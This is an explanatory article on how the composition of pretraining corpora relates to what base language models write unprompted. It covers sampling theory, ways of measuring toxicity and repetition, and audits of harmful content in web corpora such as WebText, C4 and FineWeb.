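# How the make-up of pretraining data shapes what base models write unprompted

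## What a base model does when it is given little or no prompt

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each thing that could come next. Developers train one on an enormous body of writing, most of it web pages, by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. They usually then train it further to be an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. A model that has had only the first stage of training is called a base model, and it only continues text. If the prompt is half a news story, it writes more of the story. It also writes when there is no prompt, perhaps producing a product page or some code, and occasionally one phrase repeated for pages or a burst of abuse. Since a base model learned everything it knows from its training text, a natural guess is that the make-up of that text explains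 what the model writes unprompted. Basic probability theory shows why this guess is reasonable and where it should fail.

### Tokens, corpora and sampling

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model may receive the name DEEPSEEK, for example, as D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a passage is therefore the product of the probabilities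 of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with open training data, describes a pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives the corpus's domain mixture (the proportion of each kind of text) as 76.9% general web text, 12.6% academic PDFs, 7.1% code and 3.4% mathematics. By contrast, C4, an older corpus, contains only cleaned web text.

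Developers commonly mark the boundary between documents in a corpus with a special token, and a model learns from it how documents begin. Giving the model only this token is the cleanest way to get unprompted text, although practice varies. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, gave OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 the boundary token, but gave the older GPT-1 a full stop, which mostly occurs in the middle of documents. Other researchers get near-unprompted text by using a near-empty opening. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, wrote 36 openings meant to be neutral in topic, such as "Actually," and "This article presents,".

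The person running the model can also change the probabilities before drawing from them. A temperature of t raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and near zero the program takes the top token every time (greedy decoding). *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total and discards the rest. With a total of 0.9 in the example above, "all", "the" and "your" are kept, since they add up to 0.92, and "that" can never appear.

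Nothing in this procedure marks a prompt as a request. In the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small base model from Mistral, was given the line "List three causes of World War I." and produced a page from a homework-help website, complete with user IDs and timestamps. An assistant, which has been trained further on demonstrations of good answers and on human ratings, responds to the same line with a list of causes. The difference shows even when the prompt contains no request. Kwon and Zou left the usual chat formatting off their openings because, with it, models often replied by asking what the user meant. Most of their sixteen models had still been through assistant training, so the results apply only loosely to base models.

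### The corpus as a mixture

Suppose that every document in a corpus belongs to one type: forum thread, news story, source code and so on. The probability of drawing a particular document x at random from the corpus is then

p(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ pᵢ(x)

where aᵢ is the share of documents that belong to type i, the shares add up to 1, and pᵢ(x) is the probability of x among documents of that type. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the same structure, with a hidden "concept" in place of the type. Each document begins with the choice of a concept, and the concept governs the tokens that follow.

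Training lowers the model's loss, which for a document x is −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. Averaged over the corpus, the loss is smallest when p̂ equals p everywhere. Suppose we sample from a model that reaches this minimum, at temperature 1 and beginning with the start token. The probability of a whole document is the product of its token probabilities, so the model produces x with probability p(x). Adding up these probabilities over all documents of type i gives aᵢ, because pᵢ sums to 1. If 5% of the documents are forum threads, 5% of the samples will be forum threads, and if one document in a thousand is abusive, so is one sample in a thousand. Unprompted abuse at that rate is therefore a result of successful training rather than a malfunction.

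In this argument, aᵢ is a share of documents, while developers usually report shares of tokens. Academic PDFs make up 12.6% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 corpus. If they were ten times as long as the other documents on average (an invented figure), they would make up about 1.4% of documents, and about 1.4% of samples from the start token should then resemble academic PDFs.

### Why real output departs from the mixture

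No real model fits its corpus perfectly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a perfect fit would take a prohibitive amount of data, and they prove that a well-fitted base model will produce false statements even if its corpus contains none. They expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its corpus appear only once.

A base model reproduces the share of each kind of document in its corpus more reliably than it reproduces facts. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for any set of documents by a factor s, then rescale all its probabilities to sum to 1. The slope of the loss at s = 1 is the model's share for that set minus the corpus's share. So if a model gave forum threads 8% of its probability where the corpus has 5%, lowering their probabilities slightly would reduce the loss, and training should lead to that change. Kalai and colleagues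 make this argument for the set of texts above a certain probability, but the algebra is the same for forum threads, provided that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. The argument applies only to base models, since assistant training has other objectives.

However, training only weakly corrects how often a model produces rare content. If a type of text made up 0.1% of the corpus and the model produced it 0.2% of the time, the error would add only about 0.0003 nats to the loss per document, while the total loss on a single page is hundreds of nats. Models may well produce common types of text at about the right rate but not rare ones, and toxic text is fairly rare even online. The direct evidence that models match their corpus is also weaker than the theoretical case. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) treats the match between a model's predictions and its corpus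 statistics as a working hypothesis, and supports it mainly with findings that models learn the frequencies of short word sequences, especially early in training.

The argument fails when sampling is altered. Suppose 10% of documents are code and all open with one token, while the other 90% all open with another. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities, and after rescaling, the share of code drops from 10% to 1.2%. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes code altogether. Altered sampling can also favour a less common type of document. If the other 90% were spread evenly over ninety different opening tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the share of code to 53%, because a low temperature favours documents that all open the same way over documents that open in many ways.

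People change the settings anyway, because plain sampling often produces bad text. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large, sampled without adjustment, produced incoherent text. They attribute this to the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together come up too often. Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has some real chance of occurring, though it also removes some tokens that do. The mixture argument requires sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off, which leaves the whole tail in place.

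Errors also accumulate over a long text. During training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but during generation it predicts from its own output, including its mistakes. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) measured the effect as a rise in entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, as generated text grew longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found the same rise in base models of up to about 70 billion parameters, while the models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

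They propose that sooner or later the program draws a token so rare that it appeared only once in the training data, and that with this token in the context the next predictions go astray. In their idealised version, the chance of this happening changes with the amount of training data m as m^(1/α − 1), where α describes how steeply token frequencies fall from common to rare. For prose α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps. For code α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of about −0.33. Across real models of different sizes, the exponents were roughly −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Even with an exponent of −0.1, a tenfold improvement would require ten billion times more data. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) adds that accumulated error can grow almost with the square of the length, and that perplexity, the standard per-token measure of fit, does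 not capture this. When output is compared with a corpus, the opening of a sample is therefore probably more reliable than its end.

A prompt shifts the output for a different reason, which would affect a perfect model too. By Bayes' rule, after an opening c the share of type i becomes

aᵢ pᵢ(c) / Σⱼ aⱼ pⱼ(c)

where pᵢ(c) is the probability that a document of type i begins with c. To take invented numbers, let forum text be 5% of a corpus, and let a certain opening phrase be ten times likelier in forum text than in the rest. The weights are 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for forum text and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for everything else. Forum text now makes up 0.5 / 1.45, or about 34%, of continuations. A second, independent cue of the same strength would take it to 84%.

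Xie and colleagues based a theory of prompting on this kind of reweighting. They assumed that the model fits its corpus exactly, and they saw the predicted behaviour in small models trained on an artificial corpus. A topic-neutral opening can therefore still favour some sources over others. "Actually," is presumably more common in arguments than in patents, whatever the subject, so samples that start with it should also lean towards arguments.

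The model also conditions on its own output, so the text it has already written shifts the probability of each type of text coming next. With a perfect model, these shifts cancel out over many samples, and the average share of type i stays at aᵢ. But when a poor prediction or a sampling setting shifts the text towards one type, that shift doesn't cancel out, and later tokens build on it.

### What counts as drift

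"Drift" here means a move in generated text to a subject, form or harm that the preceding context did not call for. The term is not standard. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, note its various meanings and define semantic drift as divergence from the prompt's subject, with a loss of relevance, coherence or truth. Their score measures only the switch from true statements to false ones within a generated biography. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) compares the content at the beginning of a text with that at its end. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the word means variation between repeated runs of one prompt, and in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), it describes an assistant slipping out of its usual character over a conversation.

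The mildest form is a change of subject, as when a recipe turns into an advertisement for car insurance. This may accurately reflect the pretraining data, since real web pages do the same.

Base models can also get stuck repeating themselves. Kwon and Zou count a passage as degenerate if a string of at least 10 characters occurs at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. In over 96% of these passages, the repetition continued until the token limit. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), which also counts near-empty output as degenerate, found degenerate continuations on 2.1% of prompts for a Gemma base model and 8.1% for a Llama one. Loops last because each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely, as Holtzman and colleagues showed for the vast majority of phrases they tested. Low temperatures make a model less likely to leave a loop,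 so loops may depend as much on the sampling settings as on the corpus.

People worry most about harmful content that follows an innocuous prompt or no prompt. Gehman and colleagues found that every model they tried produced such content, according to an automatic classifier that itself makes errors. Harmful content can overlap with other forms of output, as when a model repeats a slur in a loop.

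A base model that insults a user who asked for an insult is following the context, not drifting. In the pretraining mixture, a request for harm is far more likely to appear before harmful text than before other text. The rate of harmful output after such a request therefore depends heavily on the request and is a poor guide to how much harmful text the corpus contains.

### Three kinds of link between data and behaviour

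The weakest evidence linking pretraining data to unprompted output is that models whose corpora contain more of something also tend to write more of it. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each of a large set of base models, using the start token and temperature 1, and used a classifier to sort the texts by source. Across models, the share of web-like text in the output had a correlation of 0.916 with the documented share of web pages in the corpus. This high correlation does not mean the shares were equal, since it would be 1 even if every model wrote exactly half as much web text as its corpus held. Corpora that differ in one respect also tend to differ in others, and any of those differences might explain the result.

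Intervening on the data deals with that problem, because the experimenter changes the data and holds everything else fixed. Gehman and colleagues continued training GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents, using non-toxic ones for one copy and toxic ones for another. Before this training, the chance of at least one toxic text among 25 unprompted samples was 0.33. It fell to 0.09 after the non-toxic documents and rose to 0.93 after the toxic ones. The documents almost certainly caused the difference. It is still unclear whether training on uniformly toxic text at a late stage has a similar effect to including a small amount of it throughout the corpus from the beginning.

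Data attribution estimates which training documents made a model more likely to produce a given text, and resemblance alone does not establish this. The University of New Mexico describes Ministral's homework page as apparently a verbatim fragment of the training corpus. It may be, but a model trained on thousands of such pages could also write a new one. Tests of correlation and intervention can link a type of content in the training data to what a model writes, even if no single document accounts for any one output.

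## Measuring harmful and off-topic text in corpora and in model output

To link a type of content in a corpus to what a model writes, researchers need to measure how common it is in both. The rate in the output depends on how they sample text from the model. Both rates depend on automatic classifiers, since nobody can read millions of documents. When harmful text is rare, a classifier's mistakes can outnumber the harmful texts it finds.

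### Three ways to get text from a model

Prompting a model with only the start token leaves the kind of document, its subject and its style open. By the mixture argument, it is also the only common set-up in which the shares of each kind of text in the output directly estimate the shares in the corpus. Gehman and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of at most 20 tokens this way from each of five models, but they used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which probably distorted the shares somewhat.

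A topic-neutral opening doesn't specify a subject, but it influences the tone and often the kind of document. Kwon and Zou wrote 36 openings in six styles, and the topics of the output changed with the style. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational openings, step-by-step openings and bare punctuation, while article-like openings led to more medicine and biology. Within a style, the choice of opening made little difference.

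A natural prefix is the beginning of a real sentence or passage, and the model writes only the continuation. Researchers can then compare the model's continuation with the one a person wrote. The results depend heavily on which prefixes they choose. For RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut them in half. Half of the full sentences therefore scored as toxic, but only 21,744 of the first halves did, so more than a third of the 77,272 "non-toxic" prompts come from sentences that scored as toxic in full. These prompts are not typical web text, which may partly explain why GPT-2 had a 0.48 probability of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts after a non-toxic prompt, compared with 0.33 after no prompt.

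For the HAVOC benchmark in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) selected prefixes even more deliberately, using a language model to cut 10,376 web snippets at the point most likely to lead to a toxic continuation. The models under test then wrote 200 tokens per prefix by greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gives one fixed output per prefix, so it can't show how often a model would produce harmful text under repeated sampling.

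### Turning scores into rates

The simplest measure is the toxic fraction, the share of samples that score above some threshold, usually 0.5. Many papers instead report the probability of at least one toxic sample in n. If each sample is toxic with probability p, independently of the others, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one toxic sample is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of single samples are toxic, the probability of at least one toxic sample is about 22% in 25 samples and 63% in 100. The same formula can be used to estimate the single-sample rate from a reported probability. GPT-2's probability of 0.33 in 25 unprompted samples implies that about 1.6% of single samples were toxic. After further training on toxic documents, the probability was 0.93, which implies a rate of about 10%. The underlying rate therefore rose about sixfold, although the reported probability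 rose less than threefold.

When a model is given prompts, the probability p that a sample is toxic differs from one prompt to the next, so the average p is not enough to calculate how many prompts will produce at least one toxic text. Suppose a tenth of prompts lead to toxic text half the time and the rest never do. The average rate is 5%, and about 10% of prompts produce at least one toxic text in 25 samples. If every prompt had a rate of 5%, about 72% would.

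Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among n samples, averaged over many repetitions. It rises with n, so values are comparable only at the same n. For unprompted GPT-2, it was 0.44 with 25 samples and 0.65 with 100. A single sample with a wrongly high score can also set the maximum.

### Perspective API

Researchers have mostly measured toxicity with Perspective API, a free online service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. It scores from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, not on web pages or machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues compared it with their own judgements and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 GPT-2 samples. With so few texts, that difference could be due to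 chance. The correlation between scores and judgements was also lower for the GPT-2 samples, at 0.65 compared with 0.83, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance.

Gehman and colleagues read a text's Perspective API score as the probability that the text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set that was half toxic and half non-toxic. In that set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. In a corpus where only 2% of texts are toxic, the same score means odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16%. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) points out that the score also doesn't measure severity.

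The service also reacts to words that are not themselves abusive. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it flags African American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and misses hatred that takes background knowledge to recognise. Gehman and colleagues found correlations of 0.12 to 0.21 between toxicity scores and the likelihood that a text was in African American English. The correlations alone don't prove the scores wrong, but earlier studies had found that classifiers overestimate toxicity in this dialect. A model trained on more text in a dialect will presumably write more of it. Measured toxicity would then rise in both the corpus and the output, and the two would appear linked even if neither contained more abuse.

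Perspective has also changed without clear notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the number of full sentences scoring at least 0.75 fell from 25,000 to about 5,200. When they rescored the saved outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place. Perspective scores from a 2020 corpus audit are therefore not comparable with scores given to model output in 2023.

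According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stopped taking requests for access in February and will close on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat these measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so later classifiers can still be compared with it. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data and treats swearing as toxic whatever the tone.

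### Labelling with a language model

A single toxicity score can't separate a page that promotes suicide from one about preventing it. Mendu and colleagues therefore label pages as safe, topical (neutral discussion of a harmful subject) or toxic (text that promotes or enacts the harm). The labels cover five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-inflicted harm. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigns the labels using their Topical and Toxic Prompt, a long instruction with worked examples.

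To test it, they started with a million random web pages and used a deliberately over-inclusive prompt to narrow these to about 50,000. They then selected 491 that covered all the harms along with some unrelated pages. Two experts labelled every page and discussed their disagreements. The table gives results for detecting toxic pages. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are toxic, recall is the share of toxic pages that the method flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean.

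| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical and Toxic Prompt, all harms | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| – hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| – ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| – sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| – illegal activity | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| – self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Perspective API, all harms | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The prompt performs worst on hate and violence, ideological harm and self-inflicted harm, though the result for self-inflicted harm is based on only 12 toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak performance on hate and violence to pages that report someone's hateful words without endorsing them.

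The comparison is somewhat unfair to Perspective, which Jigsaw did not design to find misinformation or drug markets. Mendu and colleagues also refined their prompt on the same collection of pages, which may have inflated its score. Still, the prompt scored 0.80 to Perspective's 0.66 on a separate set of short texts from OpenAI, and Perspective's accuracy was no better than chance on another toxicity benchmark, *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025).

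The prompt works well only with the model it was written for. F1 fell to 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash, and to 0.06 with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model because it missed 97% of the toxic pages. Anyone who uses the prompt therefore depends on a company's product, much as users of Perspective did.

Language models used to judge toxicity have their own biases. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven models' labels on news comments with those of crowd workers, and found that all seven models tended to mistake the word "you" for hostility. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. The bias also appeared on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in dialogues with chatbots. Forum threads and advertisements probably address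 the reader more than encyclopedias do, so a model with this bias could overestimate the toxicity of a corpus rich in such text.

### Correcting a measured rate

Let π be the true share of toxic texts, s the share of toxic texts that the classifier detects, and f the share of non-toxic texts that it flags by mistake. The measured share m is then

m = sπ + f(1 − π)

If 2% of texts are harmful, and a classifier flags 80% of those and 3% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.016 + 0.0294, or about 4.5%. That is more than twice the true rate, and almost two-thirds of the flagged texts are harmless. False alarms also make differences in the true rate look smaller. If filtering halved the true rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall only to about 3.8%.

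Collecting the terms in π gives m = f + (s − f)π, and therefore

π = (m − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models as judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They show that the uncorrected rate is too high whenever π is below f / (f + 1 − s), which is 13% in this example. The share of toxic text in web corpora is well below that.

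The correction depends heavily on f. If the measured rate is 4.5% and we take f to be 2% instead of 3%, the estimate rises from 2% to 3.3%. With f at 4%, it drops to 0.7%. Researchers estimate f by having people label a sample, and Lee and colleagues give the resulting variance as

[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + π² s(1 − s)/n₁ ] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of texts that the classifier scores, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of non-toxic and toxic texts that people label. When π is 2%, π² is only 0.0004, so the detection rate barely matters and most of the labelling effort should go into non-toxic texts. Even if n is huge, 500 non-toxic labels leave a margin of about 1.9 percentage points either way, almost as large as the rate itself. With 10,000 labels, the margin is about 0.4 points.

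The labelled texts also have to resemble the texts being measured. On the 491 test pages, the precision and recall of the Topical and Toxic Prompt imply a false-alarm rate of about 5 or 6%. But Mendu and colleagues measured a toxic-page rate of only 2.1% in C4, and a measured rate can't be lower than the false-alarm rate if the classifier is better than chance. False alarms must therefore be rarer on ordinary pages than on the test pages, many of which discuss harmful subjects.

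The same problem arises when researchers use error rates from one model's output to correct another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge's s − f was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, and using shared error rates for both could reverse their ranking. Fiedler measured correctness, but the same algebra applies to measuring toxicity.

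In an example from Yue and Vance, crowd labels showed toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply depth. Haiku's labels showed it rising by 0.93 points, because deeper replies contain "you" more often, and the standard correction increased this to 2.02. The correction subtracts the same false-positive rate, f, from every group, which leaves the differences between groups unchanged. It then divides by s − f, where s is the true-positive rate. This enlarges the differences, including false ones. It would be safer to have people label a random sample of each group, so that each group's error rates can be estimated separately.

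### Rare outputs

Small samples can miss rare behaviour. A model that writes toxic text 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean samples in a row. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave assistant models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

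They use importance sampling to avoid drawing so many samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful text more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful sample x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities under the original and altered models. A text that is a hundred times as likely under the altered model counts as a hundredth of a text. The average weight over all samples, counting harmless ones as zero, estimates how often the original model produces harmful text. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

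*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also estimates such probabilities, using the model's activations. Importance sampling should also work for a base model given only a start token, as long as the altered model can still produce everything the original can. But it doesn't remove the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000 and the true rate is one in 10,000, the measured rate will be about eleven times the true one.

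### Changes of subject and loops

Kwon and Zou had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, give each output a topic. On a subset, two other models chose the same topic in 75% and 72% of cases, and many of the disagreements were between neighbouring fields such as medicine and biology. To compare the topic distributions P and Q of two sets of texts, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence

½ Σₜ P(t) log₂(P(t)/M(t)) + ½ Σₜ Q(t) log₂(Q(t)/M(t))

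where M is the average of P and Q. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no topic in common. The two GPT-OSS models differed by about 0.06, but two random halves of the openings already gave a divergence of about 0.075 within the GPT-OSS family. A gap that small says little about whether the models differ.

Detecting a change of subject within a text requires dividing it into segments and comparing them, for instance by giving each segment a topic label. If a labeller gave different labels to two segments on the same subject as often as different labellers disagree about a single text, about a quarter of texts that never changed subject would appear to have done so.

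The other option is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between embeddings u and v is usually 1 − u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). This method doesn't require choosing categories, but no particular distance marks a new subject, and a change of format may also increase the distance. With either method, documents from the corpus are the natural baseline, because people change the subject too. Neither method measures whether the context warranted the change.

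Loops are easier to detect, because Kwon and Zou's definition of degenerate text needs no judge. The definition depends on length, since the repetition must make up at least 5% of the output. In an output of 1,000 characters, 50 characters of repetition are enough, so a row of 50 hyphens counts as ten hyphens repeated five times. An output of 16,000 characters needs 800 characters of repetition. The definition also misses loops in which something changes each time, such as the number in a list. Before assigning topics, Kwon and Zou cut each output off where the repetition began, so their topic shares exclude the loops.

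### Whole documents and short samples

Researchers often score whole documents in a corpus but only short passages of model output. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's corpus were toxic, while the 1.6% figure for GPT-2's unprompted output is for samples of up to 20 tokens. These figures don't show that GPT-2 is less toxic than its corpus, because a document can contain many passages of that length. If a document has 50 passages and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being toxic, about 5% of documents contain a toxic passage. Toxic passages actually cluster, which narrows the gap between the document and passage rates by an unknown amount. For GPT-1's corpus of books, Gehman and colleagues scored single sentences and found 9.1% toxic, so that figure isn't comparable with the 4.3% either.

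The scoring method can also raise or lower the result. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. If this limit already applied in 2020, the "document" scores cover only the first 501 characters of each document. Mendu and colleagues avoided the limit by cutting pages into pieces of 500 characters and keeping the highest score, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per piece and independent errors, a harmless page of 20 pieces has an 18% chance of being flagged.

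Short samples also contain almost no loops. A 20-token sample is perhaps 80 characters long, while in Kwon and Zou's data, repetition began on average about 3,000 characters into the text for DeepSeek's models and later for GPT-OSS and Qwen. For toxicity, the fairest comparison with a 20-token sample generated from the start token is the first 20 tokens of a random document from the corpus, with both scored by the same version of the same classifier.

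## What audits of common web corpora have found

An audit estimates what a corpus contains by scoring a sample of its documents. Researchers' estimates of the share of documents with harmful text in English web corpora range from 0.05% to more than 6%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted as harmful, since estimates for a single corpus vary almost as widely.

Most of these corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The non-profit behind it publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages. Developers usually clean these pages before training on them, removing duplicates and pages whose text looks poor. C4 and FineWeb are cleaned versions of Common Crawl.

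### Where the toxic text in WebText came from

OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenWebText is an open replica that uses links only from posts with a popularity score of 3 or more. Each has about 8 million documents. Gehman and colleagues ran both through Perspective API and found that 2.1% of OpenWebText and 4.3% of WebText scored at least 0.5 for toxicity.

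This result is surprising because OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). The two corpora cover different though overlapping periods and share only about 29% of their documents, which may explain some of the gap. The blocklist also filters only by forum, so a toxic page linked from a permitted forum still gets into the corpus.

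OpenWebText includes the URL of every page, so its toxic text is easier to trace. Gehman and colleagues matched the URLs to published ratings of how factually reliable news sites are. Less reliable sites tended to have a larger share of documents that scored as toxic, with a moderate rank correlation of −0.35 between reliability and toxic share, but they also supplied fewer documents. The researchers then looked up where on Reddit people had shared each link. About 212,000 documents, roughly 3%, came from links shared in subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined (hid from ordinary browsing), and these documents were much more toxic than the rest.

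WebText has no such records, but Gehman and colleagues traced at least 2.3 million of its documents that also appear in OpenWebText. At least 63,000 of them had appeared in banned or quarantined subreddits, including 40,000 in r/The_Donald and 4,000 in r/WhiteRights. At least 272,000 came from news sites with low or mixed reliability. These figures are minimums because most of WebText could not be traced this way.

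### Hate and sexual content in Common Crawl

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, searched for hate speech in 5.8 million pages, drawn from 1% of the files in the late-2020 Common Crawl and filtered by language. A neural classifier trained on social media posts flagged 5.2% of pages, and an older statistical classifier flagged 4.0%. A word-list search flagged the 6.4% of pages that had at least three listed words or phrases. The three methods often flagged different pages, so their similar totals are less reassuring than they look. The word-list result also depends heavily on the threshold, since 17.8% of pages had at least one listed term and 1.2% had ten or more.

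The only check for sexual content was a list of words taken from adult websites. At least one of its terms appeared on 2.4% of pages, and ten or more appeared on 0.7%.

Luccioni and Viviano also tested a popular way of cleaning web text. A developer trains a small language model on Wikipedia, measures the perplexity of each web page under that model, and treats pages with low perplexity as high in quality. Luccioni and Viviano divided their pages into three equal groups by this score. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 3.1% of the worst group and 0.4% of the best. The score made little difference for hate speech, which a neural classifier flagged in 5.7% of the worst group and 5.8% of the best. Pornographic pages are often lists of search terms, which look nothing like Wikipedia, whereas a racist essay can be fluent.

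### Three million pages from three corpora

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft used their Topical and Toxic Prompt to label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The table gives the percentage of pages with each label. A page can have more than one kind of harm, so the other figures in a column can add up to more than the figure in its last row.

| Kind of harm | Common Crawl, toxic | C4, toxic | FineWeb, toxic | Common Crawl, topical | C4, topical | FineWeb, topical |
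|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Ideological | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activity | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Any harm | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

With a million pages per corpus, chance explains almost none of these differences, although labelling errors could explain some.

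The 2.2% that Mendu and colleagues found for sexual content in the raw crawl is close to what Luccioni and Viviano got from their word list. For hate, Luccioni and Viviano found 4% to 6%, at least 20 times the 0.2% that Mendu and colleagues found. The samples come from different crawls, but the definitions probably matter more, since Mendu and colleagues count a news report about a racist attack as topical rather than toxic. Even their toxic and topical pages together make up only 1.4%, so the older detectors were presumably also flagging a lot of text with no real connection to hate.

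FineWeb is almost as toxic as the raw crawl, which seems odd for a cleaned corpus. The reason is that a percentage depends on everything else in the corpus too. Suppose a cleaning process keeps harmful pages r times as often as it keeps other pages. If π is the harmful share before cleaning and π′ the share afterwards, then

π′ / (1 − π′) = r × π / (1 − π)

If r is 1, cleaning can throw away nine-tenths of the crawl and leave the harmful share exactly where it was. Putting in the figures from the table gives an r of about 0.5 for toxic pages in C4 and 0.95 in FineWeb. So FineWeb's cleaning would have removed toxic pages hardly any more readily than other pages. (This treats the three samples as if they had started from the same crawl, which is only roughly true, since the web changes from year to year.)

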